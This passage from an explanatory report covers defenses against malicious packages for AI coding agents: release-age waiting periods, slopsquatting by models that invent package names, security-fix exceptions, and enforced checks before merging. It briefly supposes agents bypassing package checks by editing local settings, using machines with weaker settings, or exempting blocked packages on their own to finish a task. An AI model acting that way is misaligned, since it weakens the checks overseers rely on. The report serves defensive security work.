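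After seven days, the package installs unless the registry has removed it. The wait therefore helps only if someone discovers the problem within the week.

Registries and maintainers often remove hijacked packages much sooner. Jurković looked at five 2026 attacks that added malicious code to an existing package. The bad versions were removed after between 42 minutes and 4 hours 35 minutes, so waiting a day before installing new versions would have avoided all five. For some users who didn't wait, even removal within an hour would have been too late. In the attack on the JavaScript package axios, the first known infection came 89 seconds after publication.

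These five cases probably make detection look faster than it usually is. Jurković chose attacks with detailed timelines and could not include any that are still undiscovered. The five attacks also involved packages with many users and active maintainers, who notice problems quickly. A new package under an invented name may attract much less attention. The npm package `events-channel`, which McCarty reported as malicious, was still available after 168,000 downloads.

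A strict seven-day wait protects better against hijacked packages than against slopsquatting. A hijacker may lose access to a stolen account within hours, but models may keep suggesting the same invented name for months. An attacker using that name can therefore publish the malicious version, wait a week, and then reach victims who use a waiting period.

Waiting periods could also delay the discovery of malware if everyone waits. Security companies can examine a package without installing it in a real project. In the attack on the TanStack packages, the security company StepSecurity raised the alarm 26 minutes after the first malicious release. In another of the five cases, however, the package's users noticed the problem, and they might have taken longer if more of them had been waiting.

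### What the wait costs

Jurković's proxy refused 71 downloads in its first 12 days because the package versions were too new. All the ones Jurković checked were normal releases. A refusal usually causes little trouble, because the package manager can choose an older version. Willison (2026) asked pip for a version of the program LLM that was at least four days old and received 0.30 instead of 0.31, which was three days old.

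Waiting to install a new version does more harm when that version fixes a serious flaw. If a web framework publishes an urgent security fix today, a project with a strict seven-day wait keeps the vulnerable version for another week, while attackers can study the fix to learn how to exploit the flaw. Shigeoka (2025), in *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates*, describes how even a one-day wait hindered an urgent response.

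Several tools therefore make exceptions for security fixes. Dependabot proposes them immediately, and pnpm's `audit --fix` command exempts the patched versions from the wait. In npm, a developer can turn off the wait for a single command. Holloran advises exempting one exact version rather than the whole package, since a permanent exception would also let in a later malicious release.

An agent should not decide on such exceptions alone, because when it is trying to finish a task, it may mistake a new package blocked by the waiting period for an urgent fix. A person can check whether a security notice names the exact version before allowing it.

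### Where written guidance is the only option

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a guide to writing security instructions for AI code assistants. Developers can put such instructions in a file that the assistant reads when it starts work. The instructions can cover far more than a hook, but the model may not follow them.

In the setup study, about a third of the flagged steps remained unrepaired after general reminders. Warnings about existing code reduced copying in the ETH experiment's C and C++ projects but did not stop it.

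Developers should therefore use an enforced rule when a program can check compliance from the command, the package or the setting. This applies to piped downloads, package age and unapproved install scripts. It also applies to `verify=False` in Python code, although a team may need an exception for a test server.

Other decisions depend on what the application is for. A program can check that a database table has row-level rules, but not whether the right people can read each row. Lovable's early scan had this weakness. Similarly, when an agent copies a function that serves files, whether the copy needs to check the file name depends on where the name comes from. Written guidance can remind the agent to find out, and tests can check particular cases, but no general rule can settle every case in advance.

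Guidance is also the only option for an assistant that has no hooks and suggests commands for a person to run elsewhere. Package settings still apply if they are enabled on that person's computer or by their company.

### Checks before merging

A project can repeat its package checks when an agent submits a pull request. These checks run on a separate server, so the agent cannot change the result by editing settings on the developer's computer. AWS documentation describes a build that reads each package's original publication date and fails if any version is too new.

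pnpm performs a similar check itself. Before downloading anything, it compares every entry in the lockfile with the project's waiting period. This catches a package that an agent added on a machine with a weaker setting, but pnpm honours the project's list of exceptions. If its built-in wait let a new package through earlier, it also added that package to the list, so the later check will accept it. Reviewers should therefore look closely at any pull request that changes this list.

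Checks on the code itself are less certain. Static scanners miss some flaws, and the value of a model's review depends on how it is done. A separate security review helped in Kabanov's study, but asking agents to review their own changes barely helped in the test by Deng and colleagues. Both studies used tasks likely to produce flaws, so neither measures how many problems a review would stop in everyday pull requests.

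The project must also decide what happens when a check fails. Amplifying found that projects often merge agents' pull requests without a human reviewer, so a scanner that only leaves a comment may have no effect. GitHub lets projects block a merge until a check passes, and a project can also require a person to approve changes to package lists, login code or database rules.
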